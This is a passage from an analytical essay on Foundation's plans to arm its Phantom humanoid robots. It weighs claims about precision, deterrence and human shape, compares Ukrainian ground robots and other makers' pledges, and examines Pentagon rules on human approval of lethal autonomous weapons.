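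The best reason to expect some benefit from armed humanoids is that the operator's life is not at stake. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is holding a phone or a pistol may die, while an operator would risk losing the robot. This seems to be roughly what LeBlanc meant when he claimed that robots would show greater restraint. But any teleoperated robot would have this advantage, whatever its shape.

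None of these interviews includes a test result that supports the precision claim, and no army appears to have sent an armed humanoid into an occupied building. Researchers might get good evidence by running trials in mock houses, with actors playing fighters and civilians, and comparing the mistakes of remote operators with those of soldiers. Semafor reported that Foundation plans to put its first robots on front lines "where civilians are out of reach", a sensible precaution that also makes these deployments unlikely to show whether the robots spare civilians.

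Pathak told Euronews he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from other precision weapons, such as armed drones and ground vehicles. This is reasonable as a point about regulation, but it does not establish whether humanoids would be more precise than those weapons, which an army choosing between them would need to know.

### Deterrence by a large robot force

Pathak said in the same podcast that if the US military had 100,000 robots it could show working, "it would by and large end a lot of wars before they start." He compared the effect to nuclear deterrence, which he credits with keeping the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly. LeBlanc likewise expects giant humanoid armies to cancel each other's advantages and make escalation less likely.

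The deterrence argument mixes the idea that America's enemies would hold back because they lack the robots America has with the idea that everyone would hold back because everyone has them. The first kind of deterrence would probably not last, since Pathak himself expects China to keep up.

The second relies on the nuclear comparison, which I find unconvincing. Nuclear weapons deter because even the winner of a nuclear war could lose its cities. A robot army mostly threatens other robots, which LeBlanc thinks is the attraction. But a government that stands to lose only machines has less reason to avoid a war, so robots that spare more soldiers do less to deter war in this way. Pathak also concedes that the nuclear powers kept fighting through proxies.

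The founders could reply that robots would deter in a more ordinary way, by making an invasion likely to fail. This is plausible, but it is a reason to buy whichever robots defend the most ground for the money, and those may not be humanoids.

A force of that size is a long way off. Tangermann reported in September 2026 that, according to Pathak, Foundation had rolled out around ten robots. Politis reports a price of roughly $100,000 per robot for military buyers, so 100,000 robots would cost about $10 billion before repairs and spare batteries. Pathak expects the price to fall below $20,000 once the company has built half a million, which would cut the total to under $2 billion. The Pentagon could afford either amount, but staffing might be harder. By Pathak's estimate for factories, 100,000 teleoperated robots would need 300,000 operators.

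### The argument from human shape

"How many .50-[caliber guns] do we have?" LeBlanc asked TIME, and went on to grenade launchers and Humvees. A humanoid, he said, "really unlocks the entire U.S. military". Pathak told the BBC much the same, that there is no need to reinvent tools that already exist, from screwdrivers to weapons. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Armies own enormous numbers of weapons, vehicles and buildings that suit the human body.
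2. A good enough humanoid could use all of them as they are.
3. A robot of any other shape needs special equipment, which costs money and leaves the existing stock unused.
4. So an army gets more from a humanoid than from other robots.

Premise 3 is mostly wrong about guns. A rifle has a stock, a grip and a trigger because a person has to hold it. An engineer can clamp the gun to a motorized mount and fire it with a small actuator. The mount needs only two joints to aim, one for left and right and one for up and down, and the vehicle underneath absorbs the recoil. A humanoid has to coordinate its fingers, arms, waist and legs to aim and fire without falling over. Scott Patterson, an 11-year Marine veteran who now runs a laundry robotics startup, made a similar point about the video of a Phantom loading a mortar. "You don't need a humanoid robot for that," he said, according to Focal News.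 "You just make an auto turret."

A robot doesn't need hands to carry a gun of the caliber in LeBlanc's own example. Ukraine's Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot without hands, carries a 12.7 mm (.50 caliber) machine gun.

The premise is stronger when applied to an army's other equipment. Engineers can fit a truck with remote-controlled steering, but then they have to adapt the generator, the crane and the fuel pump too. A humanoid that could work all of these might be worth having even if a specialized machine did each job better. It might suit a small outpost with many odd jobs, but specialized machines would be better for an army with a thousand identical loads to move.

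That assumes the humanoid can do the jobs at all, which is premise 2, and hands are the main obstacle. Pathak told Business Insider that the big engineering hurdle was making a dexterous hand that is also reliable, light and cheap enough to make. When he spoke to Koetsier, the fingers on the Phantom's hands could open and close only together. That works for picking up a large car part, but a person firing a rifle moves one finger while the others hold the grip. Foundation was working on a hand with tendons, driven mostly by motors in the forearm, that Pathak said would move like a human one. Griffin told the BBC it is still an open question whether the company can build hands that handle a weapon made for people.

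### How long a capable humanoid might take

Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics lab at UC Berkeley, says in comments carried by Focal News that the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can do is "a decade or even more", rather than two or three years. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and professor emeritus at MIT, told WIRED that he also expects it to take more than ten years for humanoids to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. Even in the lab, he said, a combat robot would have to cope with blocked doors and rubble on the stairs. He thinks getting from a solid demonstration to a first deployment always takes at least another ten years.

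Fankhauser and Griffin also doubt the abilities of current humanoids. Fankhauser says that commercial humanoids can barely pack goods in a warehouse, let alone open a door. Griffin's example of a hard task is jumping through a window of unknown height, landing on uneven ground and immediately finding a way through an unfamiliar building. His doubts carry some weight because he was a technical adviser to Boardwalk, now part of Foundation, and sees value in humanoids that reduce the risk to soldiers.

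Some people in the field expect faster progress. The unnamed roboticist told WIRED that robots for entering buildings were so nearly feasible that it was surprising armies did not already have them. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, told TIME that humanoids were probably a couple of years from combat, though he sells military AI and sits on the board of Figure, his brother's humanoid company.

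Pathak told Business Insider that complex missions such as extracting a target were five to ten years away. That includes the "surgical" raid at the center of the precision argument, so he and Loianno disagree less than one might expect. The pessimists could still be wrong, because AI is improving much faster than it did in the decades Brooks is generalizing from, but better software will not waterproof a robot's joints or make its battery last longer.

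These physical problems are worse for a machine on two legs. A humanoid has some 20 motors, and a minor fault can disable any of them, according to The Independent. It also typically uses power just to stand, whereas a tracked vehicle stays upright when switched off. Pathak promises about six hours of battery life for the Phantom MK-2, which Griffin said would be "very impressive" for a humanoid.

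### What ground robots have done in Ukraine

The Ukrainian army, meanwhile, already uses ground robots on wheels and tracks. They carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, or about 230 a day, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026), which takes the figure from Brave1, Ukraine's defense technology program. Most missions delivered ammunition, food and other supplies, while some evacuated the wounded or attacked the enemy with remotely controlled weapons. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make such robots, though almost none made combat models before Russia's full-scale invasion.

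A typical ground robot, armed or unarmed, is not expensive by military standards. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the cost at $10,000 to $30,000. It also reports that ground robots handle roughly 80 percent of front-line logistics and that the defense ministry wants them to handle all of it. The 80 percent figure seems surprisingly high and may be truer of some parts of the front than others, but the army almost certainly relies on these machines.

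In the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7 robot armed with a machine gun reportedly held a contested intersection for 45 days against repeated Russian assaults. Drones overhead watched for enemy movement and sent targeting data to a remote operator, who controlled the robot. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called it the country's "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position".

This is the army's account of its own success, and the robot depended on the drones and the operator. A Ukrainian army spokesperson also said there is never enough battery life or ammunition. Even so, the robot is the closest thing so far to what LeBlanc says he wants, a machine holding ground that would otherwise have needed infantry. A humanoid with a six-hour battery would need 180 full charges to stay active for 45 days, unless it saved power by sitting behind its gun, in which case it would function as a turret.

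### Moving 200 kg of ammunition

Ground robots mostly do supply runs, and Foundation says it wants that work too. For example, a unit might need 200 kg of ammunition from a depot one kilometer away, across ground that enemy drones are watching.

The usual figure for the Phantom MK-1's payload is 20 kg, so the robot would have to make ten round trips. It would walk 20 km in total, which would take about three and a quarter hours at its reported top speed, not counting loading. Pathak told Koetsier that the robot could actually carry over 40 kg, which would cut the job to five trips. The MK-1 that the BBC saw had no battery, so it could not have made any of them.

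Payloads of ground robots vary considerably by model, but those that evacuate wounded soldiers must be able to carry at least one person, or about 80 kg. A robot with that payload would need three trips, as would the Phantom MK-2 if it carries the 80 kg that Foundation promises.

To see why the number of crossings matters, assume that a drone destroys the robot on 2 percent of them. The 2 percent is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern.

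| Robot | Load per trip | Round trips | Crossings | Chance of losing the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1, usual figure | 20 kg | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Phantom MK-1, Pathak's figure | 40 kg | 5 | 10 | 18% |
| Phantom MK-2, as promised | 80 kg | 3 | 6 | 11% |
| Ground robot that can carry a casualty | 80 kg | 3 | 6 | 11% |

The army should expect to lose about $33,000 worth of robot on this job if it uses a $100,000 Phantom MK-1 carrying 20 kg, and about $3,400 if it uses a $30,000 ground robot. For the price of one Phantom, it could instead buy three of the more expensive ground robots, which could bring all the ammunition in a single crossing if each carried 67 kg.

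Pathak complained to Koetsier that in Ukraine "we" were spending $100,000 for every $1,000 the other side spent, and said the US military needed cheaper tools. An expensive humanoid that a cheap drone can destroy would have the same problem. If Foundation built an MK-2 that carried 80 kg and cost $20,000, the comparison would be roughly even, but that price depends on making half a million robots first.

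### Where legs and hands might still win

The result changes if the ammunition has to go to the third floor. A tracked robot can bring it to the building, but most have trouble with stairs, so somebody has to carry the boxes up. A humanoid working with the tracked robot could do this in ten short climbs with 20 kg each time, mostly out of sight of enemy drones. Its small payload would matter much less over 30 meters than over a kilometer.

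Foundation says it tested something like this in Ukraine, although others dispute that any demonstration took place. Pathak told Business Insider that the aim was to "carry supplies from outside to inside" so a soldier would not have to risk being shot. LeBlanc has also suggested sending humanoids into low bunkers that drones cannot reach, and Pathak wants them to map the insides of buildings. A machine with legs and hands could plausibly do all of these jobs, and none of them requires it to fire a gun.

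However, Fankhauser told the BBC that four-legged robots can cross terrain more quickly and efficiently than humanoids, and one with an arm on its back can open a door. The human shape has a clear advantage only when a job calls for legs and two strong hands at about human height, such as carrying a stretcher down a stairwell or climbing into an ordinary truck and driving it. Those jobs are useful, but they cover much less than the work of "the entire U.S. military".

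Searching a defended building is the one combat task for which Foundation's design makes real sense, because the robot might have to climb stairs, open doors, move furniture and shoot within a few minutes. But the task also combines nearly everything that Brooks and Griffin say humanoids cannot yet do reliably, and the robot's human shape could be most dangerous to the people inside. Van Rooijen finds humanoid weapons "extra worrying" because people may get used to friendly humanoids in civilian life and so fail to recognize the threat when an armed one enters.

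## How far Foundation departs from other robot makers

In a July 2026 Washington Post report, Duncan called Foundation's launch "a radical step" because many people in robotics had long opposed letting machines decide where to attack without a person's approval, and leading robot companies had promised not to arm their products.

Foundation seems unusual in its stated aim of arming a humanoid. But several other robot makers sell to the military, and people were putting weapons on robots years before Foundation existed.

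### What Duncan compared Foundation with

Duncan's two reasons are separate. A company that arms a robot but leaves every decision to fire with a soldier departs from the promises about weapons but not from the opposition to autonomous ones. Pathak eventually wants to depart from both. He told Duncan that he envisions giving armed robots more autonomy over time and reducing human involvement where speed matters, for example when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. Duncan's article also quotes Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, who doubts that the technology is ready, and Michael Horowitz, a former defense official who points out that armies already use highly automated weapons. Both were talking about autonomous weapons in general, not humanoid robots specifically. The promises not to arm robots are more useful for comparing companies, because the companies wrote them down.

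Foundation is fairly ordinary among defense startups and looks radical mainly next to companies that make warehouse robots. Duncan placed Pathak in a group of investors, startup founders and security specialists who have become more outspoken in their support for autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Semafor likewise counted Foundation among several startups "trying to build robot armies with the Pentagon". NewsNation had compared it with other humanoid robot makers in October 2025, calling it "the only known humanoid robotics firm" with such a purpose.

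Foundation's *Master Plan*, a page on its website with a 2025 copyright date, also contrasts the company with "most humanoid companies in the U.S. that have committed to non-weaponization". A startup that wants Pentagon money benefits from looking like the only humanoid maker willing to build what the Pentagon might want. Journalists like an exception to a rule, so neither they nor Foundation have much reason to dwell on companies that don't fit the contrast.

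The word "most" is hard to verify. Only two of the six signatories of the 2022 pledge, Boston Dynamics and Agility, are American companies that make humanoids. Figure, a California humanoid maker, has made its own promise. Tesla and Apptronik, two other well-known American humanoid developers, did not sign the pledge, though a company can turn down weapons work without signing an open letter. The pledge alone doesn't show that the American humanoid industry is as united as Foundation suggests.

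### What other companies accept

Boston Dynamics is the clearest example of a company that sells to governments and refuses to arm its robots. Its *Ethical Principles* says that work for government customers "tasked with preserving safety and security", including US allies, is in line with the company's mission. When Gizmodo asked in 2022 whether its work with the police contradicted its ban on weapons, a spokesperson pointed to a company post about how police, fire brigades and the military could use robots to "help keep people out of harm's way".

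LeBlanc gave nearly the same reason for sending robots to war. Foundation and Boston Dynamics both want machines to take risks that people take now, whether a Spot is checking a building for gas or a Phantom is going in first with a rifle. They disagree about what the robot may do to the people it meets. Boston Dynamics accepts such work as long as the robot does not serve as a weapon or pick out targets for one.

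Figure's promise is much stricter than the 2022 pledge. In Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, its founder says the company "will not place humanoids in military or defense applications", or in any role that requires harming people. This rules out even selling the army a robot that stacks boxes. But the promise is about where Figure itself will place its robots. Boston Dynamics has also put its ban into its sale terms, so the ban applies to what customers do with a Spot after buying it.

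Figure and Foundation started with fairly similar ambitions. Figure's founder lists "building new worlds on other planets" among the things humanoids might eventually do, and Foundation plans to use its profits to pay for a base in Antarctica, then build on the Moon and Mars. Foundation argues that it needs defense work to get there, because humanoids have to master every kind of labor and somebody has to protect what they build. Figure's founder also wants general-purpose humanoids, for factories, homes and space, but ruled out defense. Foundation's interest in weapons is therefore a choice and doesn't simply follow from wanting a robot that can do any job.

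Agility's position is less detailed. It signed the pledge not to arm its robots but remained free to sell unarmed ones to an army. ANYbotics still has the pledge on its website, with the names of all six signatories, including Agility and Unitree. Boston Dynamics kept its ban when it revised its sale terms in December 2025, more than three years after the pledge. ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics are only two of the six companies, but neither seems to have softened its position since Foundation began to talk about weapons.

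Ghost Robotics never signed the pledge. It supplies rugged four-legged robots to US special forces, and it exhibited one with a rifle in 2021. The table compares these companies with Foundation.

| Company | Military sale | Weapon handling | Weaponization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Boston Dynamics | Accepts | Probably refuses, since buyers may not use Spot "to enable any weapon" | Refuses |
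| Agility | Free to accept under the pledge | Unclear under the pledge | Refuses, as a signatory |
| Unitree | Free to accept under the pledge, but says its robots are for civilian use | Unclear under the pledge | Refuses, as a signatory, though an armed Unitree robot has appeared with Chinese troops |
| Ghost Robotics | Accepts | Accepts | Exhibited a robot with a rifle in 2021 |
| Foundation | Accepts | Accepts, and has released footage of it | Has announced it as a goal |

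Military sales are common, and Figure stands out for refusing them. Only Ghost Robotics and Foundation openly accept weapons on their robots, and of the two, only Foundation makes a humanoid.

Foundation's entry under weaponization is listed as a goal because the company has shown less than it has announced. When a TIME reporter saw the Phantom MK-1 in late February 2026, it was holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle, according to the passage quoted in *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026). LeBlanc, who was still at the company then, wanted the robot to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". The scene is at most evidence that the robot can handle weapons, since a robot can hold a replica rifle without being able to aim a real one.

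In June, Pathak told the BBC that weaponization was already part of the testing in Ukraine. In July, according to Politis, he told Euronews that he expected to begin testing options for weaponization "as early as next year", which means 2027. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he may have meant different kinds of test. If the July statement is accurate, the amateurs who filmed a robot dog shooting at targets in 2022 had gone further in arming a robot than Foundation had by mid-2026.

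### Unitree and the Chinese army

Unitree is the hardest company to classify, because it promised not to arm its robots but they have been seen armed. Robot dogs that resembled its products carried guns in Chinese military exercises in 2024. The Reuters article *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying People's Liberation Army troops on an exercise. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to a list of Chinese military companies and called it a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use. It did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

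There are several ways an armed Unitree robot could have ended up with Chinese soldiers:

- The army, or a contractor, bought the robot from a dealer and fitted the gun without telling Unitree. The company would then have kept its promise not to arm robots, although it might have done too little to check its customers.
- Unitree sold the army an unarmed robot for some other purpose. The pledge allows this, just as it allows Boston Dynamics to sell to American forces, but such a sale would fit badly with the company's statement about civilian use.
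- Unitree knew about the gun and sold the robot anyway, or helped to mount it. This would break the pledge.

The television footage is consistent with all three. The Pentagon's decision to list Unitree doesn't settle the question either, because a company can contribute to a country's defense industry without arming anything. The US government also has separate reasons to discourage its forces from relying on a Chinese supplier. The listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction.

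Unitree's statement is weak evidence of innocence. A pickup truck maker could truthfully say its trucks are for civilian use, and militias would still bolt machine guns to them. Unitree could respond more usefully by explaining how the army got the robot and what the company did when it saw the footage.

It is also much harder for Unitree than for Boston Dynamics to know its customers. According to Martina, Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or about 64 robots a day. Its Go2 robot dog costs $1,600, while a Spot cost about $75,000 in 2020. A company can hardly question every customer who spends $1,600, as it could if each spent $75,000. The robot on Chinese television was a different model, but the problem is similar. The signatories promised to review what buyers intended to do with the robots "when possible", which it often won't be for the cheapest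 ones.

Unitree is among the world's biggest producers of both humanoids and four-legged robots, while no American company has yet mass-produced either, according to Martina. The pledge therefore covers a large part of the industry by number of robots sold, but most of those robots come from Unitree, the signatory whose products have already appeared with guns on them.

Martina's main finding is that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on university research into four-legged movement, which the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programs funded. Ben Katz, who helped develop one of the robots from this research, the Mini Cheetah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to the Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". The researchers had published their findings openly so that others could build on them,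 so Unitree did nothing underhanded.

Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the same program at the University of Pennsylvania, turned the research into products through his company, Ghost Robotics. The same military-funded work therefore helped produce both a company that signed the pledge and one that exhibited a robot with a rifle. The signatories promised to keep the software they develop out of weapons, but no company can promise that about published research. Given this shared history, Foundation's origins also look fairly normal, since it inherited military research contracts from Boardwalk much as Boston Dynamics had worked for DARPA.

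The Unitree case slightly supports Pathak's argument about rivals, because it shows that China's army is willing to put guns on robots whose maker had promised not to arm them. It is weaker evidence about humanoids because the armed robots in the footage had four legs.

Whether a manufacturer approves of arming its robots affects what the rest of the industry considers acceptable, though it makes no difference to anyone facing an armed robot. By insisting that its robots are for civilian use, Unitree concedes, whether or not it is sincere, that a robot maker should avoid involvement with weapons. Foundation openly rejects that idea, and other companies could follow its example without having to hide anything.

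### Companies that build weapons on purpose

Defense contractors were arming uncrewed machines long before Foundation, and the pledge does not cover vehicles designed around a gun, such as Ukraine's ground robots with machine guns. An Israeli company has unveiled an armed autonomous vehicle for patrolling battlegrounds, according to a Washington Examiner headline. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a highly automated ship-based cannon that shoots down incoming missiles, does not need to move around. If Foundation made only weapons, people might still object to the human shape and to the autonomy Pathak wants, but nobody would say it was departing from the practice of warehouse robot makers.

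Scout AI is closer to these contractors than to Foundation, because its AI is meant for vehicles and drones whose makers have already decided to serve armies. It came to public attention in 2025, and Semafor named it alongside Foundation as one of the startups that want to build robot armies. Scout AI is good evidence that Foundation is not alone in wanting robots to fight, but not that other humanoid makers want the same, since its known business is software for other kinds of machine.

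Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, also sits on the board of Figure. Scout AI sells military AI, while Figure has the strictest policy on military work of any humanoid maker. The two roles are consistent, because Figure's promise applies to its own humanoids and does not stop a director from working on weapons elsewhere. However, investors and engineers move easily between these businesses, and a company's policy could change with the people who run it.

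Unlike the contractors, Foundation also wants to sell its humanoids to civilians. Its *Master Plan* calls for a single humanoid that can work in "manufacturing, logistics, domestic settings, including defense". Many corporate groups sell to both civilians and armies, but they mostly keep the products separate. Hyundai's businesses, for example, make family cars, Spot and tanks. A family that bought a domestic Phantom, unlike one that bought a Hyundai car, might have to wonder whether an army was using the same model to clear buildings.

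The signatories' argument about trust applies most directly here, and Foundation may be the first company to be hurt by a loss of trust. A car manufacturer deciding between two humanoids of similar quality might prefer the one its workers had not seen carrying a shotgun. Foundation could reduce the problem by giving its military robots a different name and appearance, but it would then lose some of the advantage of building one robot for everything. An army, however, might be reassured that the Phantom had already worked long shifts in a factory. Foundation has not yet sold enough robots to either kind of customer to show which effect would be larger.

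Small commercial drones are a partial precedent. Armies and armed groups have fitted grenades and other explosives to ordinary camera drones for about a decade, and people still buy the drones for weddings and holidays. This is a reason to doubt that armed humanoids would ruin the market for civilian ones. However, buyers do not usually expect a camera drone to operate around them at home and handle kitchen knives, and most drone makers did not advertise their products as weapons.

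### Whether Foundation was first

Journalists and Foundation itself have described its plans in ways that could suggest it is the first to arm a robot, the first to arm a general-purpose robot, or the first maker of humanoids to announce that it wants to arm them.

Foundation was not the first to arm a robot. In 2016, eight years before Foundation existed, police in Dallas killed a sniper during a standoff by using a robot to detonate explosives. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, describe this as the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. The police improvised a weapon from a robot that wasn't designed as one, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2022 pledge feared private owners would do.

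Others had armed general-purpose robots before Foundation. Amateurs had done it to four-legged robots by 2022, though they were customers rather than manufacturers. Ghost Robotics, which makes its robots largely for the military, had shown its rifle-carrying robot in 2021, so at least one maker of legged robots was already willing to offer an armed one to soldiers. Foundation would be taking the same step with a humanoid robot that it also wants to put in homes.

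The third record is more plausible. Foundation's *Master Plan* explicitly rejects the commitment to non-weaponization, and the company's founders repeated that position in interviews from October 2025 onward. If the company published the plan early in 2025, it announced its position some months before those interviews. Either way, the known announcements came after the 2024 launch that Duncan called radical.

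Foundation was not the first developer to put a gun in a humanoid's hands. In 2017, seven years before Foundation began, Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, released a video of his country's humanoid FEDOR firing pistols at targets. Training a robot to shoot counts as weaponization, but Rogozin denied that Russia was creating a "Terminator" and presented the shooting as a way of training the robot's skills. FEDOR, which later went to the International Space Station, was also a state-backed project, so Foundation may well be the first company to state openly that it aims to arm its humanoids.

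Even this narrower claim is uncertain, because a company that builds humanoids for the Chinese or Russian military has little reason to tell foreign journalists about its plans. NewsNation was careful to write "only known". Foundation gives interviews and invites reporters to see its robot, so it may seem unusual partly because it is more open about its work.

Foundation's departure from the rest of the industry so far rests more on its stated intentions than on the number of robots it has. Pathak's figure of around ten Phantoms in September 2026 is tiny beside the 5,500 humanoids that Unitree sold in a year. If Foundation won large military contracts, other humanoid makers, especially those that never signed the pledge, would have an example to copy and investors asking why they had not done the same. But their staff might object. When OpenAI agreed to keep working with the Pentagon in 2026,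 Duncan reports, protests followed and a handful of people in the AI industry resigned, including one of OpenAI's leading robotics experts. Foundation had already lost staff over its own turn toward defense, according to the former employee who spoke to Focal News.

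## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Foundation could arm the Phantom without letting it choose whom to shoot. A soldier in a headset could stand in the next street, aim the robot's rifle and pull the trigger. A signatory of the 2022 pledge would break it by building such a robot, even though the robot would not be an autonomous weapon. Conversely, the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System can shoot down missiles by itself, but the pledge does not cover a ship's cannon.

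| Machine | Would a signatory break the pledge by building it? | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom carrying boxes of ammunition | No | No |
| Phantom with a rifle that a remote operator fires | Yes | No |
| Phantom with a rifle that picks its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Close-In Weapon System in automatic mode | No | Yes |

The Phantom that a soldier controls is consistent with the view that only a person may decide to kill. But anyone who fears that armed robots will put the public off all robots has reason to object to both armed Phantoms.

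### Where autonomy begins

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that picks and attacks its own targets after activation. This definition comes from a Pentagon policy that the Federation of American Scientists reported on in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines the term similarly, by whether sensors or people determine the target. People still disagree about what counts, which Tan (2026) complains about in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

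A Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The New York Times reported that it was fully autonomous. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants such weapons banned, was not sure. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that a person had decided to attack gas tanks and fired the drone toward a particular gas station. The drone only had to recognize the tanks and crash into them. Sparrow said weapons had long been able to do this sort of thing. Israel's Harpy, for instance, flies around until somebody switches on an air-defense radar, then homes in on it.

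The same difficulty would arise if an army sent a Phantom to search a house, since a person always decides something, if only which house. The possible arrangements, from most human control to least, are roughly these:

1. The operator sees someone through the robot's cameras, aims and fires.
2. The operator picks out the person, and the robot aims and fires.
3. The robot picks out the person and waits for the operator's approval.
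4. The robot picks out the person and fires unless the operator stops it in time.
5. A commander chooses the house, and the robot does the rest.

Arrangements 4 and 5 are autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition, because the robot selects the people it shoots. Arrangement 3 is not one, but the operator could still have little control. An operator who has three seconds to decide, and sees little more than a figure that the software has outlined in red, will probably approve nearly everything. Whether human approval protects anyone therefore depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide, and Foundation is not known to have specified either.

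### What Foundation has said about approving shots

In October 2025 Pathak described something like arrangement 3 to NewsNation.

In March 2026, the company made a broader promise to follow Pentagon rules "requiring human authorization before automated systems can engage targets", according to DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026). This wording is the article's summary of what Foundation had told TIME, not a quotation from Pathak or LeBlanc.

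By July, Pathak was looking further ahead and described to Duncan a reduced human role in urgent situations. Duncan interviewed him directly, but his wording is also a paraphrase. It could mean that an operator can only veto a shot, or that there is no operator at all. Either way, the robot could sometimes fire without anyone confirming the shot. Pathak did not sound attached to a fixed limit. He said that nobody reaches peace and prosperity by "getting bogged down by arbitrary lines you draw."

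These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because Pathak could want people to approve every shot by the first armed Phantoms and fewer shots by later ones. But in March Foundation promised only to follow the Pentagon's rules, not to require a person's approval to fire. If the Pentagon allowed a robot to fire by itself, Foundation could build one without breaking that promise. Anyone who read the March promise as a lasting commitment to human approval would conclude that Pathak had dropped it by July.

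The promise also may not hold in Ukraine, because the Pentagon's rules cover only its own weapons. A Ukrainian unit with an armed Phantom could let it fire without human approval unless Ukrainian rules or Foundation prevented that.

Pathak's example, a robot with less than a minute to act, is a fairly weak reason to remove the operator. That can be a long time for an operator already watching the video, and a soldier in a doorway often has only a second or two. An operator might be too slow in a sudden exchange of fire, but jamming and staffing seem more likely to push an army toward autonomy. A robot that has lost its radio link can't receive approval. Sparrow says that when jamming makes continuous control impossible, some Ukrainian drones already chase a target that a person has designated. Staffing is a problem because each teleoperated robot working round the clock needs three operators.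 An army would need far fewer operators if each supervised 20 robots, but then several robots might need a decision at once.

### What the Pentagon requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does, and the March summary of Foundation's promise repeats the mistake. The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

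The important word is "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon and setting the area, time and kind of target, without seeing each target before the weapon strikes. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said in a 2023 briefing reported by Breaking Defense, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

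The directive still imposes real requirements:

- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them.
- The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

Some defensive weapons do not need the senior officials' approval, including systems like the navy's Close-In Weapon System, a cannon that shoots at objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The exemption would not cover a Phantom that selected people as targets, even to defend a base. The cannon is a poor precedent for an autonomous Phantom, since a missile flying toward a ship is much easier to identify than an enemy in a house where a family also lives.

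Horowitz also said the directive does not cover science and technology work. A research project that trained a Phantom to recognize human targets might therefore not need the senior review until the Pentagon decided to develop it into a weapon.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Under the memorandum, the update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as something the Pentagon had an opportunity to get right. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

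Observers expected a looser policy. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. An armed Phantom would be neither, so that change alone would not help Foundation much.

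The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. A commander could be accountable for a robot without approving any of its shots, so this is not a promise of human approval.

Congress has moved in much the same direction. Duncan reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed for the annual defense bill. The committee's version directs the Pentagon to "maximize" the use of AI and autonomous systems but keeps human commanders responsible for using force. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

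The Pentagon may not follow even the rules it has. That month a congressional watchdog reported that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons that recognize targets. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with its own four-star commander (McKay, 2026, *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently*). By early December a memo had set near-term deadlines for organizing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Foundation's robots work, the company would have a very sympathetic customer in the Pentagon.

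A supplier that wants stricter limits than the Pentagon's may lose its contracts, as the AI company Anthropic found in early 2026. It wanted guarantees that the military would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to make life-and-death decisions. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards, Trump officials called it a risk to national security. OpenAI kept working with the military and said it had secured protections of its own. In July it said it would not support weapons that lacked "appropriate levels of human authorization" and operating limits set by people. The word "appropriate" gives OpenAI some of the same leeway it gives the Pentagon, perhaps enough to accept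 a weapon whose operator approves a mission instead of each shot. Trump's June memorandum also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If Foundation insisted that a person approve every shot, it might face the same pressure.

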